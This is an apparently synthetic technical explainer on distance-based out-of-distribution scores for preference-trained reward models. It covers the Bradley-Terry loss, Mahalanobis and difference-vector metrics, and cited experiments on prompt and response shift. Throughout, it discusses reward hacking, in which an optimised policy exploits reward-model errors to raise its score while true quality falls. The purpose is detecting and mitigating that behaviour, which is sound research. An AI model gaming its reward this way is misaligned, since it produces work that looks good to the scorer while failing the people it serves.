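# Choosing the reference set and embedding for distance scores in preference-trained reward models

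## What a distance score measures and which choices it requires

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score that estimates how good people would find the response. Developers train it on comparisons between pairs of responses. They then use it to improve a language model's output, either by training the language model to earn higher scores or by keeping the highest-scoring of several responses. The reward model's scores are least reliable on responses unlike those in its training comparisons, and a distance score helps developers spot such responses. A network turns each text into a vector, called its embedding. The distance score grows as a new text's embedding lies further from the embeddings of a fixed collection of examples, called the reference set.

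### Preference data and the reward model

The training data is a preference dataset, which contains many prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. The chosen response opens with "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The rejected response opens with "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". The same language model wrote both, but its prompt for the rejected response left out the rule. A simple program could tell which of these responses follows the rule, but in most datasets a person or another language model makes the choice. The chosen response is the better of the two but may still be poor.

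Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns two scores into a probability. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the score. Then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the dataset. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points has a loss of 0.13, and one that it ranks wrongly by 2 points has a loss of 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A score on its own therefore does not show whether the training data contained anything similar.

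The network itself is usually a language model with a small addition. Developers take a model that has already learned from example responses (a supervised fine-tuned, or SFT, model) and attach a linear head, which is a list of weights φ with one weight for each coordinate of the embedding. If e(x, y) is the embedding of prompt and response together, the score is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = φᵀ e(x, y).

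The embedding is normally the final layer's vector at the last token of the response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, explain why this vector can help identify unreliable scores. The embedding draws on a vast amount of general text, whereas the weights φ depend only on the preference data. If the training embeddings hardly vary along some direction, the data hardly constrain the weight along that direction. The score of a response that lies far out along it then includes a large number multiplied by a poorly known weight.

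### How optimisation reaches unfamiliar responses

The language model that developers optimise against the score is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most implementations, as Lambert notes of practice in 2026, add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before optimisation and usually the SFT model. The quantity to maximise is

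average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and β sets the size of the penalty for a given departure. The penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities, not on where the preference data lie.

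Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This also departs from the reference policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an upper bound. At N = 12,500, the largest value that Coste and colleagues tried, the formula gives about 8.4.

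Either method favours responses that score well, and a response can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Harder optimisation selects more of the overrated responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) explains that as N grows in best-of-N, the selected responses become less typical, fall outside the reward model's training data, and score well because of accidental correlations. When a small Llama model answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512, although the winning scores can only rise with N. This pattern, in which the score keeps climbing while true quality falls, is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. Reinforcement learning can also move responses away from the training data, but more slowly. Teams often collect their preference pairs from the SFT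 model or a close relative, so the policy's early responses resemble the training data, but later ones may not.

### Three distances

The most common distance score in this literature is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an embedding e lies from the mean μ of the reference set, in units of the set's own spread in each direction:

D(e) = √( (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings. The nearest-neighbour distance ignores the mean and takes the straight-line distance from e to the closest reference example (or to the k-th closest, which is steadier). The cosine distance to the mean looks only at direction: it is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between e and μ.

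A toy case with two coordinates brings out how much they can differ. Let the reference set hold four examples, at (4, 3), (4, 5), (12, 3) and (12, 5). Their mean is (8, 4), and their standard deviation is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Four new items then get these distances:

| New item | Position | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Cosine to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (14, 4) | 1.50 | 2.24 | 0.017 |
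| B | (8, 8) | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.051 |
| C | (16, 8) | 4.47 | 5.00 | 0.000 |
| D | (8, 4) | 0.00 | 4.12 | 0.000 |

A is further from the mean than B in Euclidean distance (6 units against 4), but B is further in Mahalanobis distance, because the reference set varies widely along the first coordinate and very little along the second. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, prefer the Mahalanobis distance because it is sensitive to directions with little variation. Item C points the same way as the mean but is twice as long, so its cosine distance from the mean is zero. Item D lies at the mean, in the empty gap between two clusters, and only the nearest-neighbour distance identifies it as unusual.

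Zhang and colleagues use a close relative of the Mahalanobis distance that measures from the origin instead of the mean. Their score is √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M is the sum of e eᵀ over all chosen and rejected responses in the preference dataset, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix so that the inverse exists. They prove that, with high probability, an infinitely wide network's estimated reward differs from the true reward by at most a multiple of this score plus a constant. Real networks have finite width, so the theorem motivates the formula but doesn't guarantee the bound in practice. The score takes little compute because M⁻¹ stays the same throughout policy training.

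### What developers do with the number

One use of a distance score is to lower the reward of distant responses. The policy then maximises r(x, y) − γ · D, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If item B above had a reward of 3.0 and item A had 2.5, a γ of 0.5 would reduce B to 1.0 and A to 1.75, so A would rank higher. Miao and colleagues apply such a penalty during reinforcement learning, with the SFT model's responses as the reference set. Yu and colleagues apply a similar penalty in best-of-N selection, but replace distance with the error of a second network. They train this network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then use its error on a new response to measure novelty. On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% at N = 512.

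On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, their reward model's scores made selection worse, and the penalty could only reduce that effect. Accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% under the reward model alone, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Selection by low novelty alone, which still uses the reward model's internal features but ignores its score, peaked at 22.9% and ended at 22.1%.

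A distance score can also serve as a warning during training. If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution. Each response then has a p-value, which is the chance that an ordinary response would lie at least as far out. With two coordinates the p-value is e raised to −D²/2, or 0.32 for item A and 0.0003 for item B. Miao and colleagues flag every response with a p-value below 0.01 and track the flagged share as training proceeds. If the share rises, the developer should stop early or change the settings.

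The remaining use of distance scores is to seek out unfamiliar pairs for people to label. When the labeling budget is limited, these pairs are useful because they carry the most information about the poorly known weights in φ. Distance alone is a poor guide, though. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that a match between a chess champion and a beginner teaches little about either, and they combine spread in the embedding space with uncertainty about the outcome. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes the same approach, using a linear head on the embeddings of a frozen Gemma 2 model.

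In all three uses, a large distance is a warning, not proof of an error, since a reward model can score an unusual response correctly. A small distance doesn't prove that a score is sound either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three policies on preference data, each with a stronger pull towards its starting point than the last, and then optimised each against a group of three reward models. The policy with the strongest pull wrote the responses closest to the reward models' training data, by cosine distance to the mean. It also had the worst score on their measure of accumulated reward hacking, 145.8 against 31.1 for the policy with the weakest pull. Three policies fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six, so this is thin evidence for a general rule, but it does show that reward hacking can occur even when responses are relatively close to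 the training data.

### Two measures of success

Researchers usually grade a distance score by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random item from the shifted data, which differ from the training data in some known way, has a larger distance than a random item from the familiar data, with ties counting half. If two shifted items score 3 and 5, and three familiar ones score 1, 2 and 4, the shifted item is larger in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores, but it doesn't help someone choose a threshold for raising an alarm. It also measures how well a score detects a shift, not how well it detects wrong rewards. To test for wrong rewards, researchers need a stand-in for the truth, such as a much larger "gold"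 reward model.

Calibration error measures the gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy. For a pair of responses, the confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability of the higher-scoring response. Among 100 pairs with a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated model ranks 80 correctly; if it ranks 65 correctly, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins of pairs with similar confidence, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured it for a model that scores summaries in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. It rose from 14.5% on English summaries to 20.0% on the same summaries in French, Spanish or German. A reward model's confidence is thus a poor substitute for a separate check on familiarity.

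### The choices

The formula is only part of a distance score. The four below differ in almost everything else as well:

| Source | Embedding | Reference set | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward model's last layer | Chosen and rejected responses in the preference dataset | √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e) |
| Miao and colleagues | Compressed layer of a specially trained reward model | SFT model's responses | Mahalanobis |
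| Yu and colleagues | A hidden layer of the reward model | Policy's own responses to training prompts | Error of a second network |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Reward model's penultimate layer, averaged over tokens | A sample of the preference dataset | Cosine distance to the mean |

Anyone who builds such a score must answer six questions. It helps to answer them in this order because the early answers narrow the options for the later ones.

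1. Which shift should the score detect: new prompts, or new responses to familiar prompts? The two do unequal damage. In the experiment by LeVine and colleagues, translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, and translating the responses lowered it to 65.7%.
2. What counts as one item? It can be a prompt alone, a prompt with its response, or the difference between the embeddings of a chosen and a rejected response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the prompt alone, and flagged harmful requests by their distance from a collection of harmless ones.
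3. Which network supplies the embedding, the reward model or some other encoder? Miao and colleagues found that reward-hacked responses stood out clearly in their specially trained reward model and did not do so in a standard one.
4. Which layer, and which tokens? A network computes a vector for every token at every layer, and a pooling rule, such as taking the last token or the mean, has to reduce them to one vector per text.
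5. Which examples form the reference set? The main candidates are the preference dataset, which shows where the reward model had training data, and samples from the reference policy, which show where optimisation began.
6. How much of the reference set should a new item face: all of it, only the examples with similar prompts, or only other responses to the same prompt? A recipe for fish soup may lie close to the centre of a general dataset and still be a bizarre answer to a request for a goldfish poem.

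## Deciding which shift to detect: new prompts or new responses to familiar prompts

Unfamiliar text reaches a reward model in two ways. Users may send prompts unlike those in the preference dataset, such as legal questions when the dataset is mostly about cooking. Or the prompts may stay the same while the responses change, because another language model writes them or because optimisation has altered the policy. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, call these prompt shift and response shift. A developer has to decide early which one to detect, because a score that depends only on the prompt cannot restrain a policy whose responses are drifting.

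The probability of seeing prompt x with response y is P(x) · π(y|x), where P(x) is how often the prompt occurs and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers it with y. Prompt shift changes P(x), and response shift changes π(y|x). Reinforcement learning usually draws its prompts from a fixed collection, so all the movement during training is in π(y|x). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rely on this when they retrain a reward model to suit a policy that has drifted. They give each training pair the weight

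w = π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) / ( π_SFT(y⁺|x) π_SFT(y⁻|x) ),

which is large when the current policy is likelier than the SFT model to write those two responses. P(x) cancels from the ratio, so the familiarity of the prompt plays no part in the correction.

### Why a prompt-level penalty cancels

A distance score s(x) computed from the prompt alone doesn't change which response best-of-N selection picks. If a developer subtracts λs(x) from every reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, all N responses lose the same amount because they answer the same prompt.

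Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the same result, although it takes a few more lines to show. For a single prompt, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λs(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π_ref is the reference policy. The best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λs(x)) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check that π* is the best, rewrite the average as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The factor exp(−λs(x)/β) is the same for every response, so it multiplies both the numerator and Z(x), and it cancels. The penalty lowers the highest achievable value by λs(x) and leaves the policy that achieves it unchanged.

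To see how the penalties differ, suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time. The reward model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 3, and β is 1.

| Change to the rewards | Reward of A | Reward of B | Optimal probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 65% |
| Subtract 2 from both (prompt-level penalty) | −1 | 1 | 65% |
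| Subtract 2 from B only (response-level penalty) | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Halve both | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40% |

If B's high reward comes from an error in the reward model, only the response-level penalty returns the policy to its starting point.

Real training runs rarely reach the optimum, but the penalty also drops out of the individual updates. Policy-gradient algorithms raise or lower the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. Subtracting λs(x) lowers both by the same amount. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimates the average from several responses to the same prompt, so the cancellation is exact. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates it with a second network, which has to learn the penalty before it can remove it. Until then the leftover penalty makes the updates noisier, but in a plain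 policy gradient its average effect is zero:

Σ_y π(y|x) · s(x) · ∇log π(y|x) = s(x) · ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = s(x) · ∇1 = 0.

The sum is zero for each prompt separately, so sharing weights across prompts, as any real network does, doesn't rescue the penalty.

A response-level score avoids this problem only to the extent that it varies among the responses to one prompt. Most such scores also depend on the prompt. Any amount the prompt adds equally to the scores of all its responses cancels in training, but it can still outweigh the differences between responses when a developer sets one alarm threshold for all prompts.

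### What a prompt-level score can still do

The simplest use of a prompt's distance score is to leave unfamiliar prompts out of policy training. The policy then receives no rewards on prompts where the reward model may be unreliable, although training on other prompts can still change its behaviour there. A milder option is to give unfamiliar prompts less weight. This multiplies the reward and the KL penalty by the same factor, so the best policy for each prompt doesn't change. Down-weighting slows the policy's drift on those prompts and reduces their influence on the shared parameters, but with enough training, a flexible enough network would still reach the same policy as without it.

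Scaling only the reward changes the optimum. If the developer multiplies r(x, y) by a factor c(x) below 1 and leaves the KL penalty alone, the optimum is the same as with a penalty of β/c(x). Halving the reward doubles the effective β for that prompt, which in the example above reduces the probability of B from 65% to 40%. Standard GRPO divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, which cancels c(x), so the developer has to apply the factor after that division or raise β directly.

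With best-of-N selection, the developer can similarly generate fewer candidates for an unfamiliar prompt. Going from 16 candidates to 4 lowers the KL divergence from 1.84 to 0.64, by the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. A prompt-level score can also help choose which prompts to send to human labelers, the only one of these uses that improves the reward model itself. The others limit optimisation for every response to a prompt, so they hold back a good response as much as one that exploits an error.

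### Translated and scrambled summaries

The translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gave an early measure of how much harm each shift does. Their reward model was OpenAssistant's version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model. The table gives their full results, averaged over French, Spanish and German. The last column gives the AUROC of a detector they built from the reward model's scores.

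| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.631 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.728 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.771 |

Besides costing more accuracy, translated responses made the model overconfident, whereas translated prompts slightly improved its calibration.

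To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Small changes to the responses harmed calibration most, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. With larger changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This may only be because the model gives two strings of nearly random words similar scores and ranks them at chance. LeVine and colleagues doubt that the original human preference still applies to such strings. Small shifts are therefore the most dangerous, and they are also the hardest to detect, since the detector's AUROC rose with the share of altered words. Translation affected the model about as much as altering 15% of the words.

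Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This model's scores evidently depended largely on the qualities of the summaries themselves, and only to a limited extent on the text being summarised. For such a model, an alarm based on unfamiliar prompts would often go off when the scores were still usable.

The detector itself has weaknesses. LeVine and colleagues used the energy score, which for two responses y₀ and y₁ is

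−log( exp r(x, y₀) + exp r(x, y₁) ).

The energy score was chosen because it needs only the reward model's output, whereas a distance score needs training data that developers often keep private. With the threshold set for a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate was about 71% for either shift alone, far too high for a practical alarm. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the two rewards, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. Rewards of 2 and 1 give an energy score of −2.3, while rewards of 6 and 5 give −6.3, which counts as more familiar. Because a policy is optimised to produce responses with high rewards, the energy score would tend to rate a reward-hacked response as safer than an honest one. This is a good reason to measure distance in an embedding instead.

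Translation and random edits change a text without regard to its reward, so neither resembles policy drift, in which optimisation searches for changes that raise the reward. The accuracy figures show that reward models can be more fragile to new responses than to new prompts, but a developer can't use them to predict accuracy after a thousand steps of reinforcement learning.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

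Later experiments used larger models and compared explicit and implicit reward models. An explicit reward model has the linear head described earlier. An implicit one comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy defines the reward β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is high for responses that training made more likely.

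Lin and colleagues tested the two shifts separately on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same people judging both. For response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of prompts with responses from several language models, and tested on new responses to its validation prompts. Two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with further preference training, wrote the new responses, and GPT-4 judged the pairs. The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one under both shifts. The prompt-shift test also changes the responses, since summaries of news articles differ from summaries of Reddit posts. In practice, responses nearly always change when prompts do.

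Lin and colleagues also ran a wider set of tests in which a model trained on one preference dataset had to judge pairs from five others. The explicit model won 52.4% of the comparisons against the implicit model on familiar data and 95.2% on unfamiliar data. Each kind of model then labeled new pairs for two further rounds of policy training. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the policy trained with the explicit model's labels beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained with the implicit model's labels.

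A year later, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the explicit model's advantage depends on the kind of shift. They trained both types from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To shift only the responses, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase them or translate them into French or Spanish. For a change of domain they used mathematics and programming questions, which shift prompts and responses together. The average accuracies after training on UltraFeedback were these:

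| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same prompts, reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models lost 8.7 points when only the responses changed. LeVine and colleagues found a similar loss of 6.6 points for translated responses with an older, smaller model. The implicit models did better on mathematics and programming than on their own test set.

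That last result shows why all such comparisons need care, since datasets differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, an explicit Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 74.4% of pairs correctly on Chatbot Arena conversations, and one trained on Chatbot Arena itself ranked 74.1% correctly. Here too, a distance score could correctly mark the Arena data as unlike UltraFeedback, even though the rewards of the model trained on UltraFeedback were no less accurate there.

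Razin and colleagues explain the effect of rewording by working out how a single training step changes the score of some other response. If e is the embedding and only the linear head changes, an explicit model's score for a new prompt x′ and response y′ changes by

η · g · e(x′, y′) · ( e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻) ),

where η is the learning rate, g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair badly, and the dot between the embeddings is the inner product. Two responses with nearly the same embedding therefore receive nearly the same change, even if they share no words. In an implicit model the change also depends on whether the individual tokens match, and training on a chosen response can lower the reward of its paraphrase.

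In a small experiment this effect was extreme. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses expressed agreement while the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned the training pairs perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Distance in an embedding space therefore suits explicit reward models much better. An embedding that captures meaning would place the paraphrases close to the originals, so a developer using an implicit model could see a small distance and trust rewards that were almost all in the wrong order.

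### Responses from other models and from a drifting policy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that public preference datasets often contain responses from models that are out of date or unlike the policy in training. It calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling. The best evidence on unseen policies comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. It also used the reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from that policy without training it. The table shows the runs that best isolate each change. The two score columns average different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column. Before PPO the policy scored 54.1.

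| Reward model built from | Preference data | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two runs) | Tulu | 53.0 and 53.6 | 60.3 and 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two runs) | Skywork | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |

The reward model built from Llama Instruct was trained on the same preference data, with the same settings, as the two in the first row. It was slightly better at choosing among the original policy's responses, but PPO gained only about 2 points with it, compared with 5 or 6 with the Tulu models. Two more Llama-based reward models, trained on both datasets, did even worse in PPO, at 54.5 and 55.8, although they had the highest scores of all 17 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The most likely explanation is that these models judge the policy's early responses well but its later ones badly. The experiment doesn't prove this,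 because Malik and colleagues did not measure accuracy on responses from the trained policies, and PPO can also fail for other reasons, such as rewards that vary too little between responses.

Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues restricted PPO to reward models that share the policy's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so they did not test a more distant family such as Qwen. The result therefore does not show that a reward model works only for its own family. The Skywork rows are also hard to attribute to prompt shift alone, because the Tulu preference data include responses that Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote. Switching to Skywork data removes those familiar responses along with the familiar prompts.

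A separate test, which did include Qwen, used 977 prompts with responses from eight language models. Reward models tended to rank the outputs of their own base model, or of its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The tendency remained when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models trained on the same data. It is small, but it means some of a reward model's error depends on which model wrote the response, and a score computed from the prompt alone cannot reflect that.

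High accuracy on a standard dataset is little assurance that a reward model will work well in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares accuracy on UltraFeedback responses with accuracy on responses from the policy being trained. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback responses but badly on the policy's responses guided training poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

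Ackermann and colleagues studied drift, using a gold reward model to evaluate the results. They paused PPO at intervals to retrain the reward model on its original pairs with the weights w. The retraining used no new labels or responses. On a summarisation task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of summaries that the gold model scored above the reference summary was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with retraining. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the share rose from 80.5% to 89.6%.

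Part of this gain came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy at each pause, rather than from a better reward model. In a single run on Pythia, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild. To keep a few pairs from dominating, the method raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014.

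Their clearest demonstration is a toy task with one prompt, in which each response is a point on a plane. They trained a tiny reward model on points from the initial policy and then optimised the policy against it. The reward model soon became worse at ranking pairs of points from the current policy, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining with full-strength weights restored its accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal. Because the prompt never changed, a prompt-level score would have stayed the same throughout.

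## Measuring single responses or chosen-minus-rejected differences

A response-level score can use a response's own embedding or the difference between that embedding and the embedding of another response to the same prompt. The developer faces this choice when summarising the preference dataset and again when scoring a new response. The choice matters because a preference label records only which of two responses was better, so a reward model can train on thousands of long responses without learning whether length is good.

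### What a comparison teaches the linear head

Write z for the difference vector, e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻). With a linear head, the chosen response leads by φᵀz, and the loss on the pair is −log σ(φᵀz). The two embeddings affect the loss only through z. If p = σ(φᵀz) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, then differentiating the loss with respect to φ gives

gradient = −(1 − p) z,

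curvature = p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

The gradient shows that a training step moves the weights along z and in no other direction. The curvature shows how sharply the loss rises as the weights leave their best values. Its sum over all pairs is the information matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

This is ordinary logistic regression with the difference vector as its input, as Shen and colleagues point out, so the standard theory applies. With enough data, the errors in φ are roughly Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. If the embeddings of two responses differ by d, the standard error of their reward difference is √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d).

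A lopsided pair provides little information because its contribution is scaled by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.105 when one response leads by 2 points, and 0.018 when it leads by 4. It therefore takes about 14 pairs with a 4-point lead to provide as much information as one even pair with the same z.

For any direction u in the embedding space, the information about the weight along u is Σ p(1 − p)(uᵀz)². If paired responses never differ along u, every term is zero. Adding any multiple of u to φ then leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the preference data don't determine the weight along u. Plain gradient descent leaves that weight at its random starting value, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero.

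Such directions are probably common. Both responses to an English prompt are usually in English, and both answers to a programming question usually contain code. A dataset can include twenty languages but almost no pairs whose two responses are in different languages. If the policy starts to switch languages, its rewards depend partly on an arbitrary weight.

H has no inverse when the data give no information about some direction, so practitioners add a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, called a ridge. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, derives the ridge from a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ on each weight. In a direction with no information from the data, the score reflects only this prior.

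### Why single responses overstate the evidence

In Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, the matrix M sums e eᵀ over single responses instead. To compare it with H, write a and b for the two embeddings in a pair. Then

a aᵀ + b bᵀ = ½ [ (a − b)(a − b)ᵀ + (a + b)(a + b)ᵀ ].

The label depends on a − b. The loss does not depend on the sum a + b, which describes what the two responses have in common, such as their topic or language. M adds both terms with equal weight, so a direction counts as well covered if responses vary along it from one prompt to the next, even if the two responses to the same prompt never differ along it.

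Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, length and quality, and the dataset has four prompts. Both responses to a prompt have the same length, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the prompt. The chosen response always has quality 1 and the rejected one quality 0. For the second prompt, the chosen response is (2, 1) and the rejected one is (2, 0). The chosen-minus-rejected difference is (0, 1) for every prompt.

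We use a ridge of 0.1 and omit the weights p(1 − p), which would only rescale the information about quality. The diagonal entries of M are 60.1 for length and 4.1 for quality, and its off-diagonal entries are 10. The diagonal entries of H are 0.1 for length and 4.1 for quality, and its off-diagonal entries are 0. All 60 units of apparent information about length in M come from the (a + b) terms.

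Optimisation now moves the policy's answer to the second prompt from (2, 1) to (4, 1), which is twice as long and no better. The table gives the score √(vᵀ M⁻¹ v) for several vectors v, and the same score with H in place of M.

| Vector scored | With M (single responses) | With H (differences) |
|---|---|---|
| Old response, (2, 1) | 0.50 | 6.3 |
| New response, (4, 1) | 0.56 | 12.7 |
| Familiar difference, (0, 1) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
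| New response minus old, (2, 0) | 0.33 | 6.3 |

The single-response score rises only from 0.50 to 0.56, because other prompts had responses of length 4. With H, the difference (2, 0) scores 6.3, about 13 times as much as the familiar difference. This score equals 2/√0.1, the prior's uncertainty about the effect of two units of length. With a ridge of 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would be 63, so a developer has to set the ridge before choosing an alarm threshold.

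The other two combinations also give misleading scores. Scoring a difference with M makes the untested change in length look safer (0.33) than the change in quality that people judged four times (0.64). Scoring a single response with H gives a high value even to (2, 1), a chosen response in the dataset. That score measures distance from the origin, so a shorter response, (1, 1), would get only 3.2. A penalty based on it would push the policy towards short answers, although the data support them no better than long ones.

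Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, and paired responses differ at least slightly along nearly all of them, so the important quantity is the size of these differences relative to the variation across the dataset. A developer can measure this by computing H and M without weights or ridge and taking the ratio uᵀHu / uᵀMu. The ratio lies between 0 and 2 for every direction u and is close to 0 where M overstates the evidence most. If it is near 1 in every direction, the two matrices give almost the same scores.

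The gap between M and H also affects the theorem behind AdvPO, which bounds the error in the reward of a single response. Comparisons alone cannot give such a bound because they do not determine the overall level of the true reward. The proof uses an inequality from models in which every response has its own observation, but the two responses in a preference pair share one label. If the weights are wrong only along a direction in which no pair differs, all the predicted preferences are right, and the quantity that should bound the error is zero even though the error is not. The proof can be repaired, with a larger constant, if pairs differ enough in every direction in which responses vary. M can still be useful as an empirical measure. In tests against a gold reward model, the AdvPO score tended to rise as the reward model's error grew.

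### The pessimistic estimator and its reference vector

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, built their theory on differences from the start. They assume that the embeddings are fixed and that the true reward is linear in them. Let Σ be the average of z zᵀ over n comparisons, φ̂ the trained weights and φ* the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

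√( (φ̂ − φ*)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (φ̂ − φ*) ) ≤ f, where f = C √( (k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here k is the number of coordinates, B is a limit on the size of φ*, C is a constant, and γ is a small number that replaces the weights p(1 − p). The inequality confines φ* to a region around φ̂ that is narrow in directions covered by many comparisons and wide in directions covered by none.

Their pessimistic estimator rates a policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in this region would give it. If m is the average embedding of the policy's responses over all prompts, the rating is

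φ̂ᵀ(m − v) − f √( (m − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (m − v) ),

and the developer picks the policy with the highest rating. The vector v is a fixed reference vector. Subtracting it changes every policy's estimated reward by the same amount, so it has no effect on how the first term ranks them, but it can change the penalty a great deal.

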